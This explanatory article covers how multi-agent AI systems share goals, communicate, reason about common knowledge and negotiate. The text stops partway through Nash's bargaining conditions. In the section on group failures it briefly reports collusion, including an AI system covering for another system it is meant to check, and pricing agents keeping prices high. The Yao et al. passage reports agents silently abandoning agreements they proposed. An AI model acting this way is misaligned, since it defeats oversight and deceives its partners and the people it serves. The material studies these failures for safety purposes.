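# How artificial agents negotiate, communicate and plan together, and how their collective goals go wrong

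## What does it mean for several agents to have a shared goal?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal; examples include the controllers of warehouse robots and programs that trade shares. A language-model agent does this using a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with tools its developer has provided, such as a web browser or a command line. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), such agents alternate between reasoning and using their tools, and carry information between sessions in a managed memory. No sharp line separates agents from other software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems fail, tends to reserve the word for more autonomous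 and goal-directed systems. It calls the person or organisation an agent acts for the agent's principal.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory supplies the basic vocabulary for such groups. A game is any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more agents, and a payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for one of them. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff, and the second is robot B's.

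| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. If both robots keep left, a robot that switched alone would get 0 instead of 1, and the same holds if both keep right. The difficulty is that nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other. Both robots get the same payoff in every cell, so this is a common-payoff setting, where agents can fail only by coordinating badly.

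Agents share a goal only if their goals are identical, like those of teammates who win together or not at all. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals, not identical ones. Human teammates rarely have identical goals, since each may also care about who scores the winning point, but a developer can give two programs exactly the same goal.

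Now suppose the two agents work for different companies and share a server. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the server (defect).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more either way, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, with 1 each, although both agents would prefer the 3 each from mutual cooperation. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, so this is a mixed-motive setting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places such settings in a broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict. Under one popular classification of games, the vast majority are common-interest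 or mixed-motive, so most games leave room for cooperation.

### Where a group's goal comes from

In a payoff table, the agents' goals are already given. In practice, either a designer assigns the group's goal, the agents negotiate it, or it arises from their interaction without anyone having set it.

Hammond and colleagues think a common-payoff setting is most likely to arise when a single principal assigns several agents to one task. The principal may do this because parts of the task must run separately and at the same time, because the whole would be too complex for one agent, or because other agents can step in if one fails. Problems often arise because the agents interpret the goal differently. A written, machine-readable goal can orient them, but *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cautions that participants may still read it in incompatible ways, and that the text may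 go out of date as the work changes. Agents can also agree on the goal but know too little about each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says this leads to duplicated work and gaps in coverage, even when each agent behaves rationally on the information it has. For example, a task may stall because one agent has a tool that another needs and neither realises that they should talk. The designer may also have assigned the wrong goal, and good teamwork then helps the agents reach it faster.

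A negotiated goal depends on commitments, which are promises to act in a stated way that others rely on. An agent may agree to cooperate and then defect, as the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma encourage it to do. It may also intend to cooperate but promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* is about this second danger in language-model agents, whose deployment determines what they can do. Such an agent may give a reply that assumes an ability it lacks, or promise to act when some later event occurs but no longer be running by then. A commitment protects the other party only to the extent that the other party can verify it.

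When a goal arises from interaction, there is no instruction or agreement to compare the group's behaviour against. The agents may pick up an aim from one another until all of them work toward it, in which case someone who inspected them one at a time would have some chance of finding it. Or no agent may hold the aim, and it shows only in what the group does as a whole. Inspecting the agents one at a time would then be very unlikely to reveal it.

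### Why the same goal held twice is not enough

In the plainest sense, agents share a goal when they are all working toward the same outcome, but philosophers and computer scientists have found that this is not enough for them to be acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together, so the difference cannot lie in the movements. The philosopher Michael Bratman considers two people who both intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. He concludes that their detailed plans must fit together, and that each must intend them to fit, since a lucky match would not be cooperation.

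Agents can also be in equilibrium without sharing a goal. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller once analysed joint action as each member intending to do their part and having suitable beliefs about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* report Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden's objection that this analysis would count even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a shared activity.

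The account that most influenced the builders of artificial teams came from computer science. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers act at the same time and follow the same rules, with a convoy, which behaves more like a single agent. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) explain why a convoy needs more than matching intentions. In their example, drivers A and B both intend that A will lead B until B knows the way home, and each knows that the other intends this. Then A realises that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent gives up an impossible goal, so nothing stops A from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement can also collapse through a misunderstanding. B might see A make a turn and wrongly conclude that A is lost, or B might pull over with engine trouble and A might think that B now knows the way.

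Their remedy starts from the commitment of a single agent. An agent is committed to an outcome *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is achieved, that *p* is impossible, or that its reason for wanting *p* has lapsed. This definition can't be extended to a group just by replacing belief with mutual belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. (Common knowledge is the corresponding notion for knowledge.) If one member privately discovers that *p* is impossible, that member must drop the goal at once, while the group is supposed to keep it until the impossibility is mutually believed.

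Levesque and colleagues therefore ask slightly less of each member. A member has a "weak goal" if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has concluded that *p* is achieved or impossible and now has the goal of making that conclusion mutually believed. Two agents are jointly committed to *p* when three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
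- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, they mutually believe that each of them has *p* at least as a weak goal.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action, with both agents mutually believing throughout that they are carrying it out.

The definition implies that each member is individually committed to the goal. As long as a member does not believe that *p* is achieved or impossible, the two agents cannot mutually believe it, so the member keeps its weak goal, which in this case can only be the ordinary goal of bringing *p* about. The definition also implies a duty to communicate, since a member who privately learns that *p* is achieved or impossible replaces its commitment to *p* with a commitment to tell its partner. A member cannot quit merely because it suspects that its partner has given up.

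### Two robots carry a table

Two robots are carrying a table into the next room. Robot A is walking backwards and cannot see the doorway, but robot B can. B measures the doorway and finds it too narrow. If the robots have the same goal but no joint commitment, B gives up the goal and may let go of its end. If they are jointly committed, B must make sure A also believes the table will not fit, and must repeat the message if the first one is lost. If A slows down because its battery is low, B must not assume A has given up the goal. If the table does reach its place, B must tell A before leaving, or A will keep trying to move it.

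Agents also need a signal to start the job. Levesque and colleagues note that a joint intention with several parts does not commit each member to do its own part regardless of the others, because acting alone may be useless, as with lifting a piano. If two robots are lifting one together, neither should start until both are ready.

The table example also shows two gaps in joint commitment. Once B believes that the table cannot pass through the door, the definition requires it only to inform A, not to keep holding up its end until the message arrives. A designer has to make lowering the table safely part of the joint action. The definition also leaves the route open. If the next room has two doors, the robots can be jointly committed to getting the table there and still pull toward different doors. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* cites the general problem of team members following solutions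 that cancel each other out. Its remedy is to have the whole team agree on each step that involves the whole team.

Tambe had seen such breakdowns in military simulations in 1995 and 1996, in which he and his colleagues ran teams of artificial helicopter pilots that followed coordination plans written by hand for each situation. In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report. Tambe's system, STEAM, instead gave the agents general rules built on joint intentions. One agent requests a joint commitment, each teammate confirms or refuses, and a single refusal prevents the commitment. Under these rules, the commander would have had to tell its company that the engagement was over.

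The crashed scout is a harder case because it can no longer send messages. Levesque and colleagues had assumed for simplicity that mutual belief is always attainable. STEAM adds monitoring, so a team can notice when a member has failed in its role and give the role to another. A language-model agent whose session has ended leaves its partners in much the same position.

*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) argues that agents can act jointly without meeting the demanding requirement of mutual belief. In its example, General Y lays traps behind an enemy camp and moves on, leaving a soldier to inform General Z, who arrives the next day knowing nothing of the enemy. Half an hour before Z arrives, Y receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z learns of the plan from the soldier and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The two generals have defeated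 the enemy jointly, although they never both believed in the plan at the same time. Each had the right beliefs when acting, including beliefs about what the other would believe when acting. Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief. Agents still need mutual belief when they must act simultaneously. The two robots therefore need it to lift the table together, but could manage without it if one left the table at the door for the other to collect later.

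Accounts also differ on how a member may leave. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody can withdraw from a joint commitment without the others' agreement, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as possibly too strong. For Levesque and colleagues, members are released when they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, and they don't need permission. Under both accounts, a member should not leave without telling the others. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) formalizes this case, with an example in which one of three friends decides not to go to a party and tells nobody. The other two remain jointly committed to going, while she has a commitment of her own that violates the earlier joint one.

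### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by how closely the agents' goals match and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. The survey demonstrates it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on opposite driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Without the fine-tuning, the models failed in 2 of 40. Both models had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, and each would have done well with a partner trained on the same convention.

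The survey uses "conflict" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to cover every outcome of a mixed-motive setting in which some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits and mutual defection on the shared server. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which language models managed common resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Agents that serve their principals faithfully will still clash if their principals have conflicting interests.

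Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. A more worrying example would be an AI system that covers for another system it is meant to check. Colluding agents may coordinate very well, so a test that measures only how smoothly a group works would score them highly. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to diminish as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse, because these problems come from what the agents are trying to achieve.

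The survey also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures. One is emergent agency, which Hammond and colleagues define as a group showing goals or capabilities that none of its members shows alone. For example, it makes little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony lets us predict its behaviour very well, and they consider this reason enough to ascribe it. They also imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network that gradually shifts users' political views, although each bot's only task is to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Capabilities can emerge in the same way. Separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals can together design dangerous compounds.

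An emergent goal of this kind differs from a joint commitment. Jointly committed agents stop once they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, whereas termites form no such belief. Correcting the goals of individual moderation bots would not help either if those goals were already harmless. Whether a group of language-model agents can adopt a goal that no member wants was still an open question when the survey appeared in February 2025. The survey described simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control, but it reported no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents and called its own discussion of the subject "quite speculative".

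## How do agents exchange messages, and what can a receiver conclude from one?

When two robots are jointly committed to a task and one finds a doorway too narrow, it must tell the other. It needs a channel to do this, and its partner needs a way to work out what the message means and how far to believe it. Designers have given agents four main kinds of channel: typed messages, shared boards, codes learned in training, and ordinary language.

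### Typed messages

The best-known early agent languages drew on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated utterances as actions. "The door is 78 centimetres wide" informs, "How wide is the door?" asks, and "I'll wait at the door" promises. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which came out of a US research programme in the early 1990s, labels every message with the action it performs, such as *tell*, *ask-if* or *achieve*. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, followed with FIPA-ACL, a similar language with 22 actions. In FIPA-ACL, slightly simplified, robot B could report the doorway to robot A like this:

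```
(inform
  :sender           robot-b
  :receiver         robot-a
  :content          "((= (width door-2) 78))"
  :language         fipa-sl
  :ontology         building-plan
  :conversation-id  move-table
  :in-reply-to      question-3)
```

The word *inform* is the action, the only part the standard requires in every message. The content line holds the fact, and the language line names the notation it is written in. The ontology line names the vocabulary that defines "width" and "door-2" and sets centimetres as the unit of width. The last two lines let robot A match the answer to its question. A program that only sorts and forwards messages does not need to interpret the content.

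FIPA defined *inform* by the sender's state of mind. The sender believes the content, wants the receiver to believe it too, and does not think that the receiver already has a view on it. If robot B follows the standard and informs robot A that a door is 78 centimetres wide, A can conclude that B believes this, but not that it is true, since B may have measured badly. A also can't check whether B follows the standard, because no agent can inspect another's beliefs. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1998 and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Under his approach, *inform* commits B to the truth of the content, and anyone who has a record of the messages and measures the door can establish whether B broke that commitment.

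### Shared boards

Agents can also write to a store that all of them can read. In Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s, separate programs for sounds, words and grammar posted their guesses on a "blackboard" and built on one another's. The programming language Linda (1985) generalised the idea by letting one agent put a record into a shared space and another ask for any record that fits a pattern, such as any unfinished job of a certain type. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the agents that write and retrieve records in Linda never need to name each other.

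A shared board makes it easy for agents to join and leave, but the writer may not learn who has read a post, and the reader may not learn who wrote it. However, a board can create common knowledge, which private messages cannot. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider processors whose knowledge depends entirely on the contents of a memory they share. Whatever one of them knows is then common knowledge among them all. An agent that checks the board only occasionally loses this advantage, because a post then reaches it at an unknown time, much like a letter.

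### Codes learned in training

A designer can also let the agents develop their own code. In 2016 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced two methods for training neural networks to communicate. In the first, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), an agent chooses a message as it would any other action and learns from the reward the team later receives. Learning is slow because it is hard to tell from the reward which message helped. In the second, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), messages are continuous numbers during training, and the receiver's error signal flows back through the channel into the sender's network, giving the sender a direct correction for each message. After training, the agents round their messages to discrete symbols.

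One test was a riddle in which a warden takes prisoners, one at a time and at random, to a room with a light switch. They all go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and they all die if the announcement is wrong. The switch is their only channel and carries one bit. DIAL's agents learned to solve the riddle substantially faster than RIAL's. The meaning of a switch setting in the learned code depends on how these particular agents behave, so an agent from a different training run could misread it, much like the two driving models trained on opposite conventions.

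### Natural language in a typed envelope

Language-model agents mostly write to one another in ordinary prose, which needs no special training and can express nearly anything. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list the assumptions of older systems that fail when agents communicate this way. The same input may produce a different message each time. A receiver can only expect a message to have roughly the right form most of the time. The meaning can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. For example, "Friday would be ideal" may become "the target is Friday" and then "the deadline is Friday".

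The agent protocols of 2025 and 2026 put natural-language text inside messages with typed fields. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that uses A2A publishes a card, a machine-readable file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials that callers must present. Another agent can then send it a task, which has a status such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. Messages consist of text, files or structured data. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, instead connects an agent to tools and data sources.

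A2A's envelope has no equivalent of FIPA's *inform* or *promise*. If an agent writes "I can have this done by noon", the receiver must decide from the wording whether that is a forecast, an offer or a commitment. The accuracy of the status field depends on the agent that sets it. A card may carry a digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed.

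### How far to believe a report

Suppose that robot A knows the building and puts the probability that a given door is too narrow at 0.2. Robot B measures the door and reports that it is too narrow. B's sensor gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the door is too narrow or not, and B reports whatever the sensor shows. Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which the report could have come about:

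- The door is too narrow and the sensor is right: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- The door is wide enough and the sensor is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The probability that the door is too narrow is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The report has more than tripled that probability, but nearly a third of such reports would be false alarms, because most doors are wide enough.

If a third robot measures the door with its own, equally good sensor and agrees, the probability rises to about 0.95. If it only repeats what B told it, the probability stays at 0.69. Robot A therefore needs to know how reliable the sender is and where the information came from. The source becomes harder to trace when agents exchange beliefs repeatedly.

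The calculation also assumes that B reports honestly. Suppose B prefers another route and says "too narrow" half the time when its sensor shows that a door is wide enough. B then says "too narrow" for 95% of narrow doors and 55% of wide ones, so the report raises A's estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.30. If B said "too narrow" every time, A would learn nothing from the report. A can therefore draw different conclusions from the same words, depending on when B would say them.

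### Cheap talk

In these examples A knew B's reporting habits. But a sender with a stake in the outcome will choose its habits based on how the receiver reacts, and the receiver's reaction depends on those habits. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when each correctly anticipates the other. Their model covers what economists call cheap talk, which means messages that have no direct effect on either side's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified.

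Suppose a worker program knows what share θ of a server its job needs, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A scheduler sees only the worker's message and allocates a share *a*. Their interests are close but not identical. The scheduler loses (*a* − θ)², so it does best by matching the need exactly, while the worker loses (*a* − θ − 0.1)², so it does best with 0.1 more than it needs.

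If the scheduler believed exact figures, a worker that needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6 and get the 0.6 it wanted. A scheduler that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the worker would then ask for 0.7 to get the same amount. So no code in which the worker reveals its exact need is an equilibrium.

A vaguer code can be. Suppose that the worker says only "low" or "high", with a boundary at *t*. On hearing "low", the scheduler knows that the need lies between 0 and *t* and allocates the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "high", it allocates (1 + *t*)/2. A worker exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise workers just beside the boundary would switch. Its ideal share, *t* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two allocations:

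*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

This gives *t* = 0.3. The scheduler allocates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A worker whose need is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both allocations. Workers with smaller needs prefer the allocation for "low" and those with larger needs prefer the one for "high", so no worker has a reason to lie.

With a bias of 0.1, the same condition rules out three messages. At each boundary, the worker's ideal must again lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general equation, which at this bias makes each interval 0.4 wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest interval had almost no width, the next two would have to be about 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which together exceed the whole range. Three messages are possible only if the worker's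 bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

A code with three messages would collapse to two. Suppose the two programs agree that "low", "middle" and "high" each cover a third of the range of needs, and the scheduler allocates 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 in response. A worker that needs 0.3 tries to get 0.4, which is closer to 1/2 than to 1/6, so it sends "middle" although its need is low. Only workers that need less than 0.23 still send "low". In response, the scheduler cuts the allocation for "low", which leads more workers to send "middle". The boundary falls to 0.16 and then 0.10 over the next two rounds, and by the seventh round no worker sends "low". The boundary between the two remaining messages settles at 0.3.

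The worker's bias hurts the worker too. With two messages, the scheduler's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing, and the worker's is 0.041. If the worker could commit to reporting the exact figure, the scheduler's loss would fall to zero and the worker's to 0.010, but the worker can't make that commitment credible with words alone.

Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval the true value lies in. (Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum* to the paper corrected errors in the proof of one theorem, which still holds.) The most informative equilibrium becomes more informative as the two agents' preferences move closer together. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to make its messages informative. The payoffs alone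 don't guarantee that two agents will find the most informative one. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that, in general, even approximating the best equilibrium for the sender is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. It gives efficient methods for cases where the number of possible states is fixed and for cases where the receiver has only two actions.

The limit of two messages assumes that the need can take any value. Wolitzky shows that a slightly biased sender can be fully honest if the state comes in steps, because it can no longer exaggerate by a little. If jobs needed exactly 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of the server, a worker that claimed the next step up would overshoot its ideal by 0.15, while the truth would leave it only 0.1 short, so it would tell the truth. Some biased senders can also be believed about comparisons. In an example by Chakraborty and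 Harbaugh that Wolitzky retells, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to buy either one and doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from "Both are excellent", but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Saying which is better raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well.

### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Even two agents that have identical goals, never lie and always believe each other can fail to act together if their messages might get lost, because joint action can depend on what each agent knows about what the other knows.

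Halpern and Moses introduce the subject with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice can now reason that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. So she says yes to the second question, and Bob does the same.

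The children could not have worked this out without their father's public announcement. Alice already knew that somebody was muddy, but she could not be sure that Bob knew it too. The announcement made the fact common knowledge. Telling each child in secret would not have helped.

Two muddy children need two levels of knowledge (each knows, and each knows that the other knows), and ten muddy children need ten. In the coordinated attack problem, no finite number of levels is enough. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

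General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. B receives it, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B doesn't know whether it got through, so A must confirm the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the next level requires another message.

A short proof shows that no plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose that one does, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages with which both generals attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack in that case too. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. If the smallest number is zero, B attacks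 without ever having heard of a plan, which the problem rules out.

Halpern and Moses prove more generally that, over a channel that may lose messages, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. (If both generals have perfect clocks, for instance, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.) Common knowledge can be unattainable even when delivery is reliable. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender cannot tell which. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver knows the content. The receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it must wait a further second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level takes another second, so the content never becomes common knowledge. If both have a perfectly accurate common clock and the message includes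 the time at which it left, its content becomes common knowledge one second after that time. Real clocks always differ slightly, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nothing new can become common knowledge in a practical computer network. The same is true of people, since no two listeners take in a sentence at exactly the same instant.

*Common knowledge revisited* notes that the definition of common knowledge seems to require each agent to learn infinitely many facts. Halpern and Moses reply that the muddy children don't learn these facts one by one. The announcement puts them in a situation in which everyone knows that someone is muddy and that they are all in this situation, and the other facts follow from that. The obstacle to common knowledge is that all of the agents must enter such a situation at the same moment.

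### The electronic mail game

The generals' demand for certainty looks unreasonable. In real life an agent would surely act if the odds were good enough. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that coordination can break down even among agents who accept some risk. In the version that Strzalecki (2014) gives in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, the enemy is strong or weak with equal probability. Anyone who attacks a strong enemy gets −2. Against a weak enemy, the payoffs are these:

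| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only general A learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, A's computer automatically sends general B an e-mail, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has, say, a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

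If B has received nothing, the enemy is most likely strong, so B waits. If A's computer sent one message and got no answer, either the message or B's confirmation was lost. A lost message is a little more likely (0.53 against 0.47), because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. If the message was lost, B has received nothing and waits. Even if B were sure to attack when the confirmation was lost, attacking would give A an average of 0.53 × (−2) + 0.47 × 1, or about −0.58. So A waits, although A knows that the enemy is weak.

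The same reasoning applies to B after one message. Either B's confirmation was lost, in which case A waits, or A's next message was, and again the first is more likely. So B waits. The same argument then shows that A waits after two messages, and it can be repeated for any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they still don't attack.

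The generals would do better with fewer confirmations. Suppose A's computer sends a single e-mail and B's never replies. B can then attack whenever the message arrives. Against a weak enemy, A expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from attacking, more than the 0 from not attacking, so attacking is an equilibrium. A's only remaining risk is that the message is lost, and the attack usually succeeds. With automatic confirmations, each general might hesitate at some number of messages, and each must worry about when the other might hesitate.

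Rubinstein thought it hard to believe that people would behave as his analysis predicts. Strzalecki explains why they might not. If each player can reason only a limited number of steps ahead, and expects opponents to reason fewer steps still, they all attack once enough messages have been exchanged. He cites an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. But as they repeated the game, the number they required rose until coordination became impossible, which brought their behavior closer to Rubinstein's prediction. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet in public but never all at once.

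### What agents settle for

Computer networks coordinate despite these theorems because most tasks need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker states that real systems can reach. If every agent receives a broadcast within two seconds of the others, they can all act within two seconds of one another. For two robots lifting a table, a gap of a few milliseconds is small enough, because the brief tilt does no harm. If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, the agents can be sure that everyone will act eventually. Agents that work in numbered phases can each act on a fact at the end of phase 3 by their own count, even if their clocks disagree.

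If messages can be lost, no plan can guarantee even that the second general will eventually attack, but a plan can make it highly likely. If each messenger independently has a 10% chance of capture, the chance that three messengers carrying the same order are all captured is one in a thousand. The first general can send three and attack at dawn without waiting for an answer.

These shortcuts let the agents' views of the world differ for a time. The sites of a distributed database, for example, record a transaction at slightly different times, so their histories briefly differ. Halpern and Moses call this a "window of vulnerability". It is harmless if no agent acts on the fact in question in the meantime. Designers can often treat the fact as common knowledge if the agents will never observe anything that could contradict that assumption.

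### How well do language-model agents track what a partner knows?

This theory assumes that a receiver draws the right conclusions about what its partner knows, but language-model agents often do not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2025 benchmark by Agashe and colleagues that used two cooperative games, the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own, much as each muddy child sees every forehead except their own. The agents performed competitively where common knowledge was clear but struggled as the games demanded more reasoning about other players' minds.

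In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a common stock, each for its own private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both chose their purchases simultaneously. If they asked for more than the stock held, both got nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds, in same-model and mixed pairs. Each model could find the best joint allocation on its own when given all the information, which suggests that failures in the games came from the interaction.

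Where the agents' projects conflicted most, cheap talk raised pairs' joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. Even where both agents could have everything they wanted, it raised the figure from 57% to 87%, because there were several good plans and the agents had to choose the same one.

Still, a language model that judged the transcripts labelled 21% of all rounds as having "misaligned mental models", meaning that the agents understood the situation differently. That figure is only a rough guide, since the judge's labels agreed only moderately with people's labels on a sample of 40 rounds. Wiping one agent's context after every round also reduced the share of rounds with the best joint result, by about six percentage points for GPT-5 mini and eight for Qwen, but not for Claude, which tended to use more of its conversation turns.

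In the most informative comparison, Yao and colleagues gave pairs of Qwen and GPT-5 mini both agents' complete project details in their instructions before the conversation. The share of rounds with misaligned mental models fell from 37.5% to 1%. The researchers suggest that the models may trust facts in their instructions more than the same facts from a partner. But the drop could also have occurred because the instructions were complete, whereas a partner might mention only part of its plans. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The three models tested were also not the strongest of 2026, and none was a flagship.

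Better knowledge of the partner hardly changed how often agents in those same pairs abandoned an agreement, which went from 14.8% to 13.8% of rounds. In some games, the agent that had proposed a split later worked out a new allocation from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning its own proposal. Its partner had understood the message correctly but was still wrong about what would happen next.

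## How do agents negotiate an agreement?

Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still want different things. If both would rather have some agreement than none, they have a reason to negotiate, which means exchanging offers until they agree or one gives up.

### What there is to agree on

Suppose that two delivery companies share a depot, and each has an agent to bargain over its use at night. The depot has a loading dock, open for ten hours, and eight chargers for electric vans. An agreement is any division of the hours and the chargers, and the set of all such divisions is the space of possible agreements. Company A handles heavy cargo and has few electric vans, while company B has many, so their agents value the two issues differently:

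| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| **One dock hour** | 6 | 2 |
| **One charger** | 5 | 10 |

Each agent would score 100 if it got everything. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50. Both do better if A trades its four chargers, worth 20 points to A, for B's five hours of dock time, worth 30. B gives up dock time it values at 10 points and gains chargers it values at 40. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, call this kind of exchange across issues log-rolling. Agents that settled the dock before they mentioned the chargers could easily miss this trade.

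| Agreement | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both | 50 | 50 |
| A gets the dock, B gets the chargers | 60 | 80 |
| A gets the dock and 2 chargers, B gets 6 chargers | 70 | 60 |
| A gets everything | 100 | 0 |

An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other agreement gives one agent more without giving the other less. The even split in the table is not efficient, but the other three agreements are, including the one that leaves B with nothing. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine how the agents divide the gains.

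A rational agent refuses any agreement worth less to it than its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. If A could rent space elsewhere and score 40 points that way, it would turn down any agreement worth less than that.

### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- It is Pareto efficient.
- If the agents are in identical positions, they gain equally.
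- It does not depend on the units in which each agent's payoffs are measured.
- If some agreements that the agents would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

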